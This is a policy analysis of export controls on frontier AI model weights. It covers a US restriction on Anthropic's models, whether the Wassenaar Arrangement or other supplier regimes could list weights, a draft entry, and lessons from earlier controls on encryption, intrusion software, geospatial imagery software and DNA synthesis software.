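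Still, BIS can publish a control quickly. The 2018 Act exempts most export control rules from the usual duty to take public comments first, and BIS can put a rule into effect the day it publishes it. Mayer Brown mentions one suitable option, 0Y521, a control list category for items that BIS wants to control before it has settled on a permanent entry. BIS could have used it to state which abilities worried it and applied the same test to every developer. That would have taken longer than a letter, perhaps by some weeks, so a letter may make most sense as a stopgap until a public rule is ready, as happened with Nvidia's chips. Commerce had published no such rule when it withdrew the letter to Anthropic.

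Courts offer limited protection in either case. The Act also exempts export control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency, so a challenger has to show a more serious fault, such as that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress protects from economic sanctions. But that protection is in the sanctions statute, and Lutnick acted under the 2018 Act, which has no equivalent clause.

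Lutnick lifted the control a week after Legion sued, which left a court much less reason to rule on it. This could easily happen again, because a letter that lasts eighteen days can do a company great harm and be withdrawn before a judge decides whether it was lawful, whereas a list entry stays in force long enough for someone to challenge it. The threat to reimpose the license requirement remains, and no court has tested it.

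Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect, since the government publishes neither the test nor the list of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model while denying it to the other party's, or holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's. It offers no evidence that either has happened.

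Critics came from the right as well. The Foundation for American Innovation, which had supported the ENFORCE Act, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 release. Its author had predicted that the voluntary program would become compulsory licensing, and now considered the prediction correct.

Most of these critics want the government to have some power over dangerous models. On the day it received the letter, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure, and the Center for American Progress would add mandatory disclosure and court review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep their red-team tests classified but publish and update a compute or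 capability threshold, so that developers know when to expect a review. A compute threshold would resemble the one in 4E091, but it would trigger a test rather than a license requirement.

A letter is also harder for other countries to adopt than a control list entry. Members of a supplier regime need a shared description of the item they are controlling. 4E091 contained one, whereas Lutnick's letter named two products of one American company. Japan or Germany would have had to decide for itself what made the two models dangerous before it could apply a similar control to its own developers.

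## Whether a supplier regime could list model weights

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the obvious choice among the four supplier regimes for an entry on model weights, because its dual-use list already covers computers, electronics and many kinds of software. Its members also control some AI models without naming them. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains that the controls apply to software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and to technology "required" for that item to reach its controlled performance. An image-recognition model trained to guide one type of military drone would probably meet the first test. A chatbot would meet neither, even if an army used it to plan operations, because nobody designed it for a listed item. Governments that want to control the weights of general-purpose models would therefore need a new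 entry.

### From a national proposal to national law

Only a participating state can propose a change to the lists, though companies and researchers can suggest one to their own government. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018), whose account of the process dates from about 2013, describes a proposal form with thirteen sections. The government gives the text it wants and the technical reasons for it. It also has to say whether the item is available outside the membership, whether states could control it in practice, and whether another regime already controls it. One section is for a date for members to review the entry.

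If Japan wanted an entry on weights to pass in 2027, it would upload its proposal to a secure website by about early March. Technical officials from the member states, meeting as the Experts Group, would discuss it from spring to autumn. They settle some proposals quickly and hand the harder ones to working groups, which look for wording and numbers that everyone can accept. Expertise France's *Updating the control lists*, a training script from a French government agency, reports about 100 proposals a year and describes an informal vote in June and a binding one in September. A policy group then considers the experts' list, and the plenary adopts it in December. A single state's reservation is enough to stop a proposal. Under an unwritten rule, a proposal can stay under consideration for three years, after which its sponsor has to withdraw and rewrite it.

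Governments then have to write the plenary's decision into their own law. The European Union updated its list in September 2026 to reflect the regimes' 2025 decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). At that speed, a Japanese proposal of March 2027 would reach European exporters eighteen months later, in September 2028, if nobody objected. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that adding a new technology can take up to three years.

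### The selection criteria

The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) publishes the criteria for its dual-use list. An item must be a major or key element for developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. A footnote ties those capabilities to the Munitions List, Wassenaar's separate list of weapons and other military items. Members also consider whether the item is available outside the participating states, whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime controls it.

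BIS's fear that AI would help people build weapons of mass destruction does little to meet the military test, because Wassenaar deals with conventional arms. Hacking gives a government a better argument. Expertise France lists a Munitions List entry for software specially designed or modified for offensive cyber operations among the changes made between 2016 and 2019. A government could argue that the best closed models are now a key element in developing such software. Other members might reply that military programmers also rely on ordinary laptops and compilers, so the proposer would have to show that these weights give an army something it could not get from tools already on the market.

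Closed weights do worst on the criterion of foreign availability. The United States, which has the strongest closed models, is a member of Wassenaar, but China, which has the strongest open ones, is not. If the criterion concerns the same item, closed weights pass easily, since no outsider has the file for Claude Fable 5.1. If it concerns an equivalent item, the answer depends on how much their lead matters, and in October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that lead at six or seven months for cyber capabilities. The second reading seems closer to practice. According to *Revising Export Control Lists*, when members debated removing controls on satellites, they probably heard evidence that non-members sold objects with similar functions.

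The slow procedure makes this problem worse. Suppose the Japanese proposal described the abilities of the best closed models in March 2027. If the gap stayed the same, developers outside Wassenaar would match those abilities by about October 2027, before the plenary had voted and nearly a year before the entry took effect in Europe. The members would therefore have to write the entry for models that did not yet exist.

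Effective control is harder to judge. Few companies can train a model of this size, so governments would know whom to regulate, and those companies already have commercial reasons to guard the weights. But Brockmann points out that electronic transfers are much harder for authorities to detect than shipments, and that proving one happened may require digital forensics. A control on weights also wouldn't cover what users learn by querying the model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that policymakers have largely neglected this problem in their focus on chips and weights. Still, the criterion can hardly require perfect control, since the lists already include plenty of software and technology that can be emailed.

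Members could specify controlled weights fairly clearly by using training compute. A poorly chosen measure can cause serious problems, as it did in computer controls. CoCom, the Cold War predecessor of Wassenaar, eventually defined a controlled computer by its "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. *Revising Export Control Lists* calls this a made-up metric that no company used for anything else, so manufacturers had to take new measurements to find out whether they needed a license. AI developers, by contrast, already plan their budgets in training operations. Refinements such as BIS's rules on distillation and its moving floor are harder to specify clearly.

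The last criterion is overlap with other regimes, which is not a problem for chatbots because none of those regimes has a general entry for model weights. It could become a problem for biology models if the Australia Group listed them first. Wassenaar does not normally control items that another regime already lists, but its members can add their own control if they need wider coverage or have different aims.

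### What the public-domain and research notes would release

Two general notes apply across the dual-use list, one for technology and one for software. According to Global Affairs Canada's guide, the technology note exempts basic scientific research, the minimum information needed for a patent application, and anything "in the public domain". The software note also exempts software in the public domain. The regimes define the public domain almost exactly as the EAR define "published", and add that copyright does not count as a restriction on further dissemination.

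Open weights would therefore fall outside a Wassenaar entry, however the members classified weights. As under the American rules, it would be unclear whether weights released behind a download form or under a restrictive license are in the public domain. The 42 member governments might answer differently. If Tencent released a model for use everywhere except the European Union, Canada might consider it in the public domain and Germany might not.

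The research exemption is narrower than it sounds, because the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) defines basic scientific research as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, not primarily aimed at a practical goal. That would exclude a company training a coding assistant. But a university that trains a large model to study how abilities emerge with scale could arguably claim that its unpublished weights are exempt and send them to a colleague in Moscow. Few universities can afford such a training run, so this gap would be small for chatbots, but it would be much larger for biology models, which take far less computation.

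Another exemption applies only to software. Members generally do not control software that anyone can buy at retail and install without much help from the supplier, and the Australia Group's version expressly includes electronic sales. If Wassenaar classed weights as software, a developer could sell copies of a closed model online to any customer, forbid buyers to pass them on, and plausibly need no license. If Wassenaar classed weights as technology, the developer would lose that exemption, but the university could claim the one for research.

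Members could write an entry that overrides these notes. They have done something similar with another part of the technology note, which exempts from control the minimum information needed to install and repair an item, except for a few listed technologies. Overriding the public-domain exemption would be a far bigger step, because universities, publishers and software companies in every member state rely on it.

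### A draft entry

Reduced to plain words, a plausible entry might read:

A supplier regime's entry for model weights could cover the parameters of any AI model that its developer trained with 10²⁷ or more operations and that scores above a set level on an agreed test of hacking ability when its safeguards are removed. The entry would exclude parameters in the public domain and any model no more capable than the best model in the public domain. It would lapse after two years unless the participating states renewed it.

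The compute threshold, chosen here only as an example, is ten times the American one and would soon be out of date. If the leading developers increase their training compute fourfold each year, which fits BIS's remark that they scale up several-fold, the largest training runs will grow eightfold in the eighteen months between proposal and European law. An entry that covered only the largest model in March 2027 could cover dozens by September 2028. Meanwhile, better training methods would let developers build equally capable models with less compute than the threshold. If developers get 2.5 times as much out of the same computation each year, as Moonshot reportedly did between K2 and K3, then after eighteen months about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations will be enough to match a model that took 10²⁷.

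In the 1990s, Wassenaar's computer threshold took around two years to go from proposal to national law. Computers probably doubled in performance in that time, so members had to guess how far ahead to set it. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it would rise sixteenfold over the same period.

The hacking test in part (b) would compensate for some of this, but the members would have to agree on the test and be able to see it. The United States keeps its benchmark for frontier models classified. It would not share that benchmark with a group that includes Russia, and Russia would be foolish to accept a control whose scope only Washington could check. If the test were public, a developer could study the questions and train the model to fail them. The members might well drop part (b) and go back to compute alone.

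Under Note 2, someone has to decide which public model is best. BIS could ask the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy for a technical opinion. Wassenaar has a secretariat in Vienna but no laboratory, so each government would have to decide for itself. An Italian company might then be able to export a model without a license when a Japanese company would need one for the same model.

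Model weights also fit the regimes' definition of technology as poorly as they fit the American one. They are not clearly software either, since the regimes define software as a collection of programs, each a sequence of instructions, and a weights file contains no instructions. The drafters could avoid this problem as BIS did, by naming the parameters themselves as the controlled item, and could add a definition that applies only to this entry. They would still have to list the entry under either technology or software and accept the exemptions that apply to that heading.

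Updating is probably the worst weakness, because every later change also requires consensus. If the entry has no expiry date, one state can keep an outdated threshold in force by refusing to raise it. An expiry date, as in Note 3, would instead let one state end the control by refusing to renew it. A schedule that raised the threshold fourfold each year would avoid the annual vote but would commit 42 governments to a forecast. That may be the least bad option, since even a poor forecast would go out of date more slowly than a fixed number.

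### Forty-two members and a veto

*General Debate Statement* (Molnár 2026) recalls that the Wassenaar Arrangement began with 33 states in 1996. It now has 42, including the United States, most of the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India, Türkiye, Ukraine and Russia. According to Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals for new entries on its control lists since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They call Russia's use of its veto arguably the most significant challenge facing the export control regimes.

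Russia might not lose much from an entry on weights, since American and European companies are very unlikely to send it their best models anyway. But it would gain little either, and states do not always vote on the merits of an item. *Revising Export Control Lists* notes that several states have blocked every change in a given year to make a wider political point.

Other members besides Russia have reason to hesitate. The January 2025 rule treated companies from the United States and 18 partners as trusted. All of those partners except Taiwan are in Wassenaar, which leaves 24 of its 42 members outside the trusted group, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Mexico. Their companies would have faced a presumption of denial. A Wassenaar entry would not require any member to presume denial, since each state makes its own licensing decisions. But these 24 could reasonably suspect that the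 United States wanted them to agree to a control it would then apply to them. Any proposal would be better received if the United States gave an assurance about how it meant to license exports to other members.

It is also unclear whether the United States would make the proposal. Bromley and Maletta report that in March 2025 the Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contacts with foreign governments. Another member could make the proposal instead, but one without a frontier developer would struggle to make the technical case, and the other members would want to know the US government's position.

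China applied to join in the 2000s, but its application stalled because members were concerned about its proliferation record. A list entry for weights would therefore not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, although many non-members copy the lists into their own law and China might choose to do so. Bromley and Maletta suggest that members review China's application as a step toward reducing the use of export controls for retaliation. Chinese membership would bring the developers whose absence matters most under a control on weights, but it would also give their government a veto over the text.

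The plenaries have continued to produce small changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records revised entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. The members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer thought had military significance. The statement mentions no entry on AI. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) describes the work on the lists in exactly the same general terms. The members scheduled their 2026 plenary for December in Vienna, under a South Korean chair.

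No government appears to have publicly proposed that Wassenaar list the weights of general-purpose models. This is weak evidence that none has tried, because members keep their proposals and discussions confidential, and outsiders might never hear of a proposal that failed in the Experts Group.

### The other three regimes

| Regime | Participants | Russia | China | AI models within its field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
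| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states | Yes | No | General-purpose models, if they matter for conventional military capabilities |
| Australia Group | 42 states and the EU | No | No | Models for designing toxins, pathogens or genetic sequences |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 states | Yes | No | Models for designing or guiding missiles and drones |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 states | Yes | Yes | Models for enrichment, reactors or weapon design |

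The Australia Group has the best prospects of listing model weights. Like the other regimes, it decides by consensus, but it is the only one without Russia. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) finds that it has been the most consistent of the four at agreeing changes to its lists. It has a standing meeting of technical experts on new technologies. A separate meeting of licensing and policy officials can usually approve a list change without sending it to the plenary. Members have also occasionally approved changes between meetings by a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline.

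The group already controls one kind of genetic design software. Its October 2025 list covers machines that make strands of DNA or other nucleic acids longer than 500 bases. It also covers software designed for those machines, if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. A biological design model, which proposes new proteins or gene sequences, can do the design step, but it falls outside the entry unless it was designed for such a machine. A model that only proposes sequences also doesn't meet the requirement to build the genetic elements.

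Extending the entry to cover weights would be easier than writing the general entry for Wassenaar. The group already lists pathogens and toxins of concern, so an entry could cover models trained on sequence data from those pathogens. Developers know what data they used, and the test would not go out of date every time chips improved. A compute threshold could exclude small academic models, and the 2023 executive order's figure of 10²³ operations for biology models would be a starting point.

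The exemptions for public-domain information and basic research would then remove much of what was left. Academic laboratories build many of these models and publish the weights, and some of the unpublished models would count as basic research. The entry would mostly affect companies that keep their models private, such as drug developers, which have good reasons to share them with foreign partners. The group also tends to act on experience. *Revising Export Control Lists* explains that members could control far more of the 75 million chemical substances known at the time, but they concentrate on those that someone has used, or tried to obtain, for weapons. Without a known case of an attacker using a design model, some members may prefer to wait.

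The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) calls on Australia, which hosts the Australia Group, to take the initiative on AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as it did on chemical exports after Iraq used chemical weapons in 1984. The Australia Group (2025) lists discussing emerging technology among its members' activities, but no proposal to control design models seems to be public.

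The missile and nuclear regimes could list only models specific to their fields. A model trained to steer a long-range missile, or to tune the centrifuges of an enrichment plant, may already count as controlled software or technology because of its link to listed equipment. A general chatbot that explains rocket engines is a poor candidate. On the form that the Nuclear Suppliers Group drew up in 2010, a government proposing a control describes the item's non-nuclear uses and how the control would affect non-nuclear trade, and nearly all use of a chatbot is non-nuclear. The group has shown that it can handle many proposals, approving 54 of about 120 in a review that ran from 2010 to 2013. Much of its main list had by then gone largely unchanged since the 1970s.

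### The case for a listing and the case against

Doubts about whether the regimes suit intangible items predate the control on model weights. Reed College professor Alex Montgomery said in 2020 that the trouble with the regimes was that they "do work well for physical objects" (Export Compliance Daily, *Multilateral Export Control Bodies Need Modernization, Experts Say*). CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* argues that future regimes will need better mechanisms for intangible items, including AI systems, and leaves open whether to create one new regime or several small ones.

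Brockmann thinks that controls on all widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade, but he would consider Wassenaar or EU entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition systems. These entries would include technical parameters to help exporters classify the models used in these technologies. He also wants governments to widen their controls on military end uses and to publish guidance on when a model counts as "required" technology or "specially designed" software. Governments would not need Russia's agreement to publish this guidance.

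Brockmann's proposal would work for a model with one purpose. Experts can measure a facial recognition system's error rate, its customers are often police forces or armies, and a licensing officer can judge what a given buyer wants it for. But the proposal leaves out the models that BIS set out to control, which are dangerous because they are good at nearly everything. An official who reads an application to export such a model to a bank learns very little about what the bank's successors, or a thief, might do with it. The proposal will satisfy people who think the main risk lies in specialized military and surveillance systems, but not those who fear general capabilities. The second group still has to explain how 42 governments could describe these capabilities in a list that takes at least a year to change.

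The best argument for trying to list weights multilaterally is that a control by one country pushes business to its competitors. If only the United States required licenses, a bank in India could turn to a French or Canadian developer with a comparable model. A Wassenaar entry would put those developers under a similar requirement. The EU would copy the entry into a regulation that applies in all its member states, including Cyprus, which is not in Wassenaar. This argument gets weaker as Chinese open models improve, because the bank can download one of those regardless of what Wassenaar members agree.

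A proposal can also be useful when it fails. Wassenaar's experts discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing. The members could not adopt them together, which SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes to the Russian veto, and a number of governments and the EU then introduced them separately. A government that expected Russia to block an entry on weights might still propose one, since the other members' experts would have to agree on a threshold and a definition that their governments could use in national controls.

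## What earlier controls on software show

Governments have tried to control software before. The Wassenaar states have listed encryption since the Arrangement began and tools for breaking into computers since 2013. In 2020 the United States controlled a program that trains neural networks to search satellite images, and asked Wassenaar to do the same. In 2021 the Australia Group listed software for machines that make DNA. People can copy these items as easily as model weights, and governments had to define each one precisely enough for exporters to know whether they needed a license.

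### Encryption

An encryption program scrambles a message using a secret key, which is a string of ones and zeros called bits. Someone without the key can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. In the usual kind of encryption, where the same key scrambles and unscrambles the message, a 64-bit key therefore takes 256 times as long to find this way as a 56-bit key.

Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters* explains that Wassenaar at first covered encryption of any key length unless an exemption applied. The main exemption for software was the general one for programs sold at retail. On 3 December 1998 the members agreed in Vienna to base the controls on key length. They would control general encryption products with keys longer than 56 bits and mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits, according to a news story that mailing-list user Xena - Warrior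 Princess (1998) reposted the next day.

Five months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, had built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, a 64-bit key would have taken about twenty months, or twelve days with fifty such machines. The limits therefore roughly separated encryption that a rich government could break from encryption that it could not. But according to the reposted story, the latest programs for electronic commerce typically used keys of 128 bits or more, so the limits covered the products that businesses most wanted.

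In 1998 the Wassenaar members freed weak encryption that they had previously controlled, but they also stopped applying the general retail exemption to encryption software. A shop-bought program with a 128-bit key, previously exempt, now needed a license. The Canadian government was therefore partly right to call the changes "significant relaxations", and Electronic Frontiers Australia was partly right to complain in *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998* that 33 nations had bowed to American demands to restrict encryption. The IAB, the board that oversees the Internet's technical architecture, deplored the changes in its *1998 Statements on Cryptography* because they further limited the availability of encryption software.

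The members wrote a special note for mass-market encryption in place of the general exemption. A product qualified if anyone could buy it at retail and install it without much help, if the user could not easily change how it encrypted, and if its key was at most 64 bits long. The supplier also had to give the authorities technical details on request. Encryption software in the public domain stayed off the list, as Electronic Frontiers Australia acknowledged.

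Wassenaar members did not apply the rules uniformly. Until 1998, Wassenaar exempted retail encryption software, but Australia refused to. An Australian defense official told Taylor that the country's signals intelligence agency had always considered the exemption an oversight (*preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries*, 1998). An Australian company therefore needed a license to export a program that a competitor in another member country might have exported freely.

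Taylor reported that the 64-bit limit would run for two years before a review, and the members then dropped the limit. In June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security followed by allowing mass-market treatment for encryption with longer keys for the first time. The members kept the 56-bit limit for products that did not qualify for the note, but governments made it much easier to comply with. By 2015 most encryption products could leave the United States under a license exception, though exporters often had to register them or submit them for review first.

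Key length and training compute are both numbers that the developer knows before exporting anything. Limits based on either go out of date, because ordinary products soon exceed a threshold that once singled out the strongest ones. For mass-market encryption products, the members decided that strength should not matter if anyone could buy the product in a shop, rather than keep raising the limit.

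A retail exemption would not work for closed weights. It would let a developer sell copies of its best model to anyone, which a control on weights is meant to prevent. Governments could accept the spread of strong encryption because banks and shoppers needed it and hostile governments could obtain it anyway. The two-year review is a better precedent for a weights entry, since it made the members reconsider an outdated number.

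### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added two kinds of surveillance tools to their control list: equipment for monitoring Internet traffic on a large scale and what they called "intrusion software". Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) says the latter is commonly known as spyware or "state trojans". Human rights groups had found governments using such products against journalists and dissidents.

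Under the definition, intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The members excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs that help an owner find a lost device.

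They listed the equipment and software specially designed to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, such as the program that a police force uses to send spyware to a suspect's phone and collect the results. They did not list intrusion software itself. If they had, a dissident who crossed a border with an infected phone could have been exporting a controlled item. They also listed the technology required to develop intrusion software, and this caused most of the trouble.

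The European Union added the entries to its list at the end of 2014. The United States published only a draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). BIS proposed to require a license for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions beyond exports for the US government. It would by default deny licenses for products with "zero-day" capabilities, which could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. Applicants would also have to hand over the relevant source code on request.

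BIS acknowledged that the draft covered penetration-testing products, which security companies use to break into clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses. It also said the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It admitted it did not know how the rule would affect business, and asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

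Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a router made by a German company. To show that the flaw is serious, she writes a program that uses it to take over the router, and she wants to send the program and an explanation to the manufacturer. Under the draft, she would probably have needed a license. BIS might well have granted it, since it promised to look favorably on certain business partners in friendly countries, but hackers could have used the flaw while she waited. She could have avoided the license by publishing everything on a website, because the EAR do not cover published information, but hackers would then have learned of the flaw at the same time as the manufacturer. The January 2025 exemption for published weights was odd in the same way, since a developer could publish weights to everyone without a license but could need one to send them privately to a single company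 abroad.

A security company would also have faced the problem inside its own offices. An American firm that showed unpublished research to an Indian analyst in Virginia would have made a deemed export. Companies with staff in several countries could have needed licenses for ordinary internal discussions.

The technology industry and groups that had campaigned against spyware objected to the draft rule. ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* listed a substantial increase in controlled items, a strict licensing policy and narrow exceptions among the draft's effects. Privacy International, which supported controls on surveillance tools, said the draft lacked strong and clear protections for research. The Open Technology Institute (2015) filed joint comments with other civil society groups and the computer scientist Collin Anderson.

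BIS was partly at fault. The Wassenaar list sets out what members should control, but each member decides which licenses to grant and which standing exceptions to offer, and BIS had chosen to offer almost no exceptions. Even under a more generous licensing policy, though, the researcher's technology would have stayed on the list. BIS shelved the draft, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the text.

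The members agreed on changes in December 2017. The entry for technology no longer covers "vulnerability disclosure", which includes reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, so the researcher in Boston could now write to the German manufacturer without a license. Nor does it cover "cyber incident response", which includes sharing information about an attack with those who have to deal with it. The members also narrowed the words about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and exempted software that only provides updates with the permission of the device's owner or administrator.

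The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its own rule in October 2021. BIS's *Federal Register Notices 2021* lists the effective date as 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the plenary. Ankura's *BIS Expands Controls on Biotechnology Software and Cybersecurity Items* notes that the rule created a license exception allowing exports of the listed items to many destinations, with tighter limits on sales to governments and other customers in countries that concern the US government.

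Defining controlled weights by their hacking ability could repeat a problem with the 2013 spyware controls. The members meant to control spyware, but they described what it does, and defenders' tools do many of the same things. A model that is good at finding flaws is also useful to both attackers and defenders. In the dispute over Fable, Anthropic said the supposedly dangerous technique essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

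The 2017 solution would be hard to copy for model weights. The members could exempt reporting a flaw to a manufacturer because it is a specific act with a specific recipient. A German bank might want the weights of a strong model on its own computers so that it can check its code without sending that code to an outside company. Once the bank has the weights, its employees or a thief can use them to attack someone else's code. An exemption for defensive use would therefore depend on the recipient's promises, and a government would still have to decide which recipients to believe. The 2021 license exception is a more useful precedent because it takes account of who receives the item.

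### Geospatial imagery software

The United States placed export controls on one kind of AI software on 6 January 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created ECCN 0D521. *Sovereign by necessity*, a paper on national AI capability, starts its account of export controls on AI almost three years later, with the American chip rules of October 2022.

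The entry covers software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, to analyze satellite pictures and similar data. Suppose an analyst wants to count the aircraft at every airfield in a country. She marks some aircraft and some other objects in the pictures. The software adjusts the examples of aircraft to a common size, color and orientation, trains the network on both sets, and uses it to find more aircraft by matching their rotational pattern. The entry applies only to software that does all of this and provides a graphical interface for marking the objects.

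Such a detailed definition was probably based on a particular product. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Amends Regulations Governing Export and Reexport of Geospatial Imaging Software* (2020) suggests that the software was in the residual class EAR99 until the government reviewed it, apparently after someone asked how to classify it. The detail made it easy for exporters to tell whether they had the item, but also easy for competitors to avoid the control. A company that left out the graphical interface, or trained its network without first rotating the examples, would have had an uncontrolled product that did much the same job.

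The entry also missed newer methods. *Self-Destructing Models*, a 2022 paper on the misuse of general-purpose models, describes how someone used only open-source software to adapt CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, to analyze satellite images. CLIP was not specially designed for satellite images, so the entry did not cover it. The entry also controlled the program that did the training, not the trained network by itself, so a company could arguably have exported the finished weights without a license.

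BIS put the software in 0Y521, its temporary category. It required a license for every destination except Canada and allowed only one exception, for shipments to or by the US government. An item normally stays in the category for one year. BIS can extend this twice, by a year each time, if the US government has proposed the control to a supplier regime. For any further extension, the head of BIS must determine that it is in the national security or foreign policy interest of the United States, and BIS must publish that determination.

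The United States made a proposal to Wassenaar in the first year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). But the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2021 they had too little time to discuss it. BIS extended the control for a year in January 2021 and again in January 2022, the second time so that the government could keep seeking the members' agreement. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, the members failed to adopt several major proposals. Wassenaar does not seem to have adopted the entry, though there is no public account of who, if anyone, blocked it.

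The control has almost certainly lapsed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still contained the entry in June 2026, but gave 6 January 2023 as the date on which the software would become EAR99 unless BIS reclassified it or extended the control. The latest amendment it cited was the January 2022 extension. The entry's presence is weak evidence that the control is still in force, because the same table contains an epoxy for hiding components from X-rays, with an expiry date in 2016. 4E091, by contrast, has no expiry date.

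If BIS used the same series for weights, the government would have to propose the control to a multilateral regime to keep it beyond the first year. But Wassenaar did not accept 0D521 within three years, even though it had a simpler definition than any likely entry for weights. The pandemic explains part of the delay. Even without a pandemic, a proposal for general-purpose weights would probably need more discussion than a proposal for satellite-imagery software.

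### Software for making DNA

The Australia Group's entry went much more smoothly. BIS worried that someone could use software to make a pathogen or toxin from a digital sequence, without obtaining any controlled organism or genetic material. The machines that build DNA from such sequences were already on the control list, and in November 2020 BIS proposed adding the software for operating them. The Australia Group's members considered the same control at a virtual meeting in May 2021 and adopted it by their silence procedure. The American entry, 2D352, took effect on 5 October 2021, eleven months after BIS proposed it (Federal Register, 2021).

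The entry covers software only if its developer designed it for the listed machines and it can design and build working genetic elements. The members used the general exemptions for retail and public-domain software instead of writing special ones.

One of the four commenters on the American proposal objected to the words "capable of" because an exporter might not know that its software could do something it was never meant to do. BIS replied that controlling only software designed to make pathogens would be far too narrow, since someone could use other software for the same purpose. This answer is reasonable because the first test already limits the entry to programs for a small class of machines, and a company that writes such a program should know roughly what it can do.

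Another commenter feared that the control would damage trade and research with allies. BIS answered that exports to Australia Group countries generally would not need a license, and it estimated that the whole rule would lead to about 15 license applications. That low estimate helps explain why the rule caused so little opposition, though it does not show how well companies have complied.

Australia Group members have since changed the entry without changing the wording on software. In November 2022 their list covered machines designed to make nucleic acids longer than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5 percent. By October 2025 they had lowered the length to 500 bases and removed the error-rate condition. Because the software entry refers to the listed machines, it now also covers programs for the newly added ones. The lower length threshold made the control stricter, whereas Wassenaar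 members had relaxed their threshold for encryption.

One commenter argued that the part of the 2018 Act on emerging technologies covers only technology, not software. BIS replied that "technologies" there also includes software and physical goods. On that view, the power would extend to model weights whatever type of item they are.

The same part of the Act requires the Secretary of State to propose that the relevant supplier regimes control any technology identified under it. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied partly on the power over emerging technologies when he restricted Anthropic's models. If the government formally identified advanced models under that provision, it would have to seek a multilateral control on them.

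### How weights compare

Closed weights share some features with each of the earlier items, but they lack the narrow function that made the Australia Group's entry workable.

| Item | Does it have a narrow function? | Can exporters apply the test? | Does the test stay useful as technology improves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Yes, but nearly all software needs it | Yes, by key length | No, because longer keys become normal |
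| Intrusion software tools | Partly, because defenders use similar tools | Often, but it depends on what the tool is designed for | Mostly |
| Geospatial imagery software | Yes | Yes, by a list of features | No, because other methods do the same job |
| DNA synthesis software | Yes | Usually | Mostly, because it refers to a list of machines that members can update |
| Closed weights | No | Yes, by training compute | No, because developers need less compute for the same ability |

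A control on weights would have one practical advantage over the controls on encryption, which is that it would apply to far fewer companies. Thousands of companies put encryption in their products, and many of them had never dealt with export controls. Only a few companies can train a model with 10²⁶ operations. They can afford lawyers, and BIS could quickly explain a rule to all of them. This advantage will shrink as computation gets cheaper, and it would be much smaller if the threshold were low enough to cover biology models.

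AI models' lack of a narrow function is harder to overcome. Wassenaar's drafters often rely on the phrase "specially designed", but it would exclude nearly every general-purpose model that worries governments. The alternative is to control models according to what they are capable of. The objection to "capable of" in the DNA entry is much stronger when the control isn't tied to a listed machine, because developers and users often discover what a model can do only after its release.

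*Mind the Gap*, a 2024 paper on military uses of AI, argues that export controls should concentrate on training data. Its reasoning is that AI systems contain no distinct software or hardware that governments could restrict without also hindering ordinary computing, and that only what the systems learn from data is unique to them. This is a good objection to controls on training programs, such as 0D521. It applies less well to 4E091, which covers model weights, because weights are the result of that learning. But BIS identified the controlled weights by the amount of computation used to train them, which indicates little about what the model learned.

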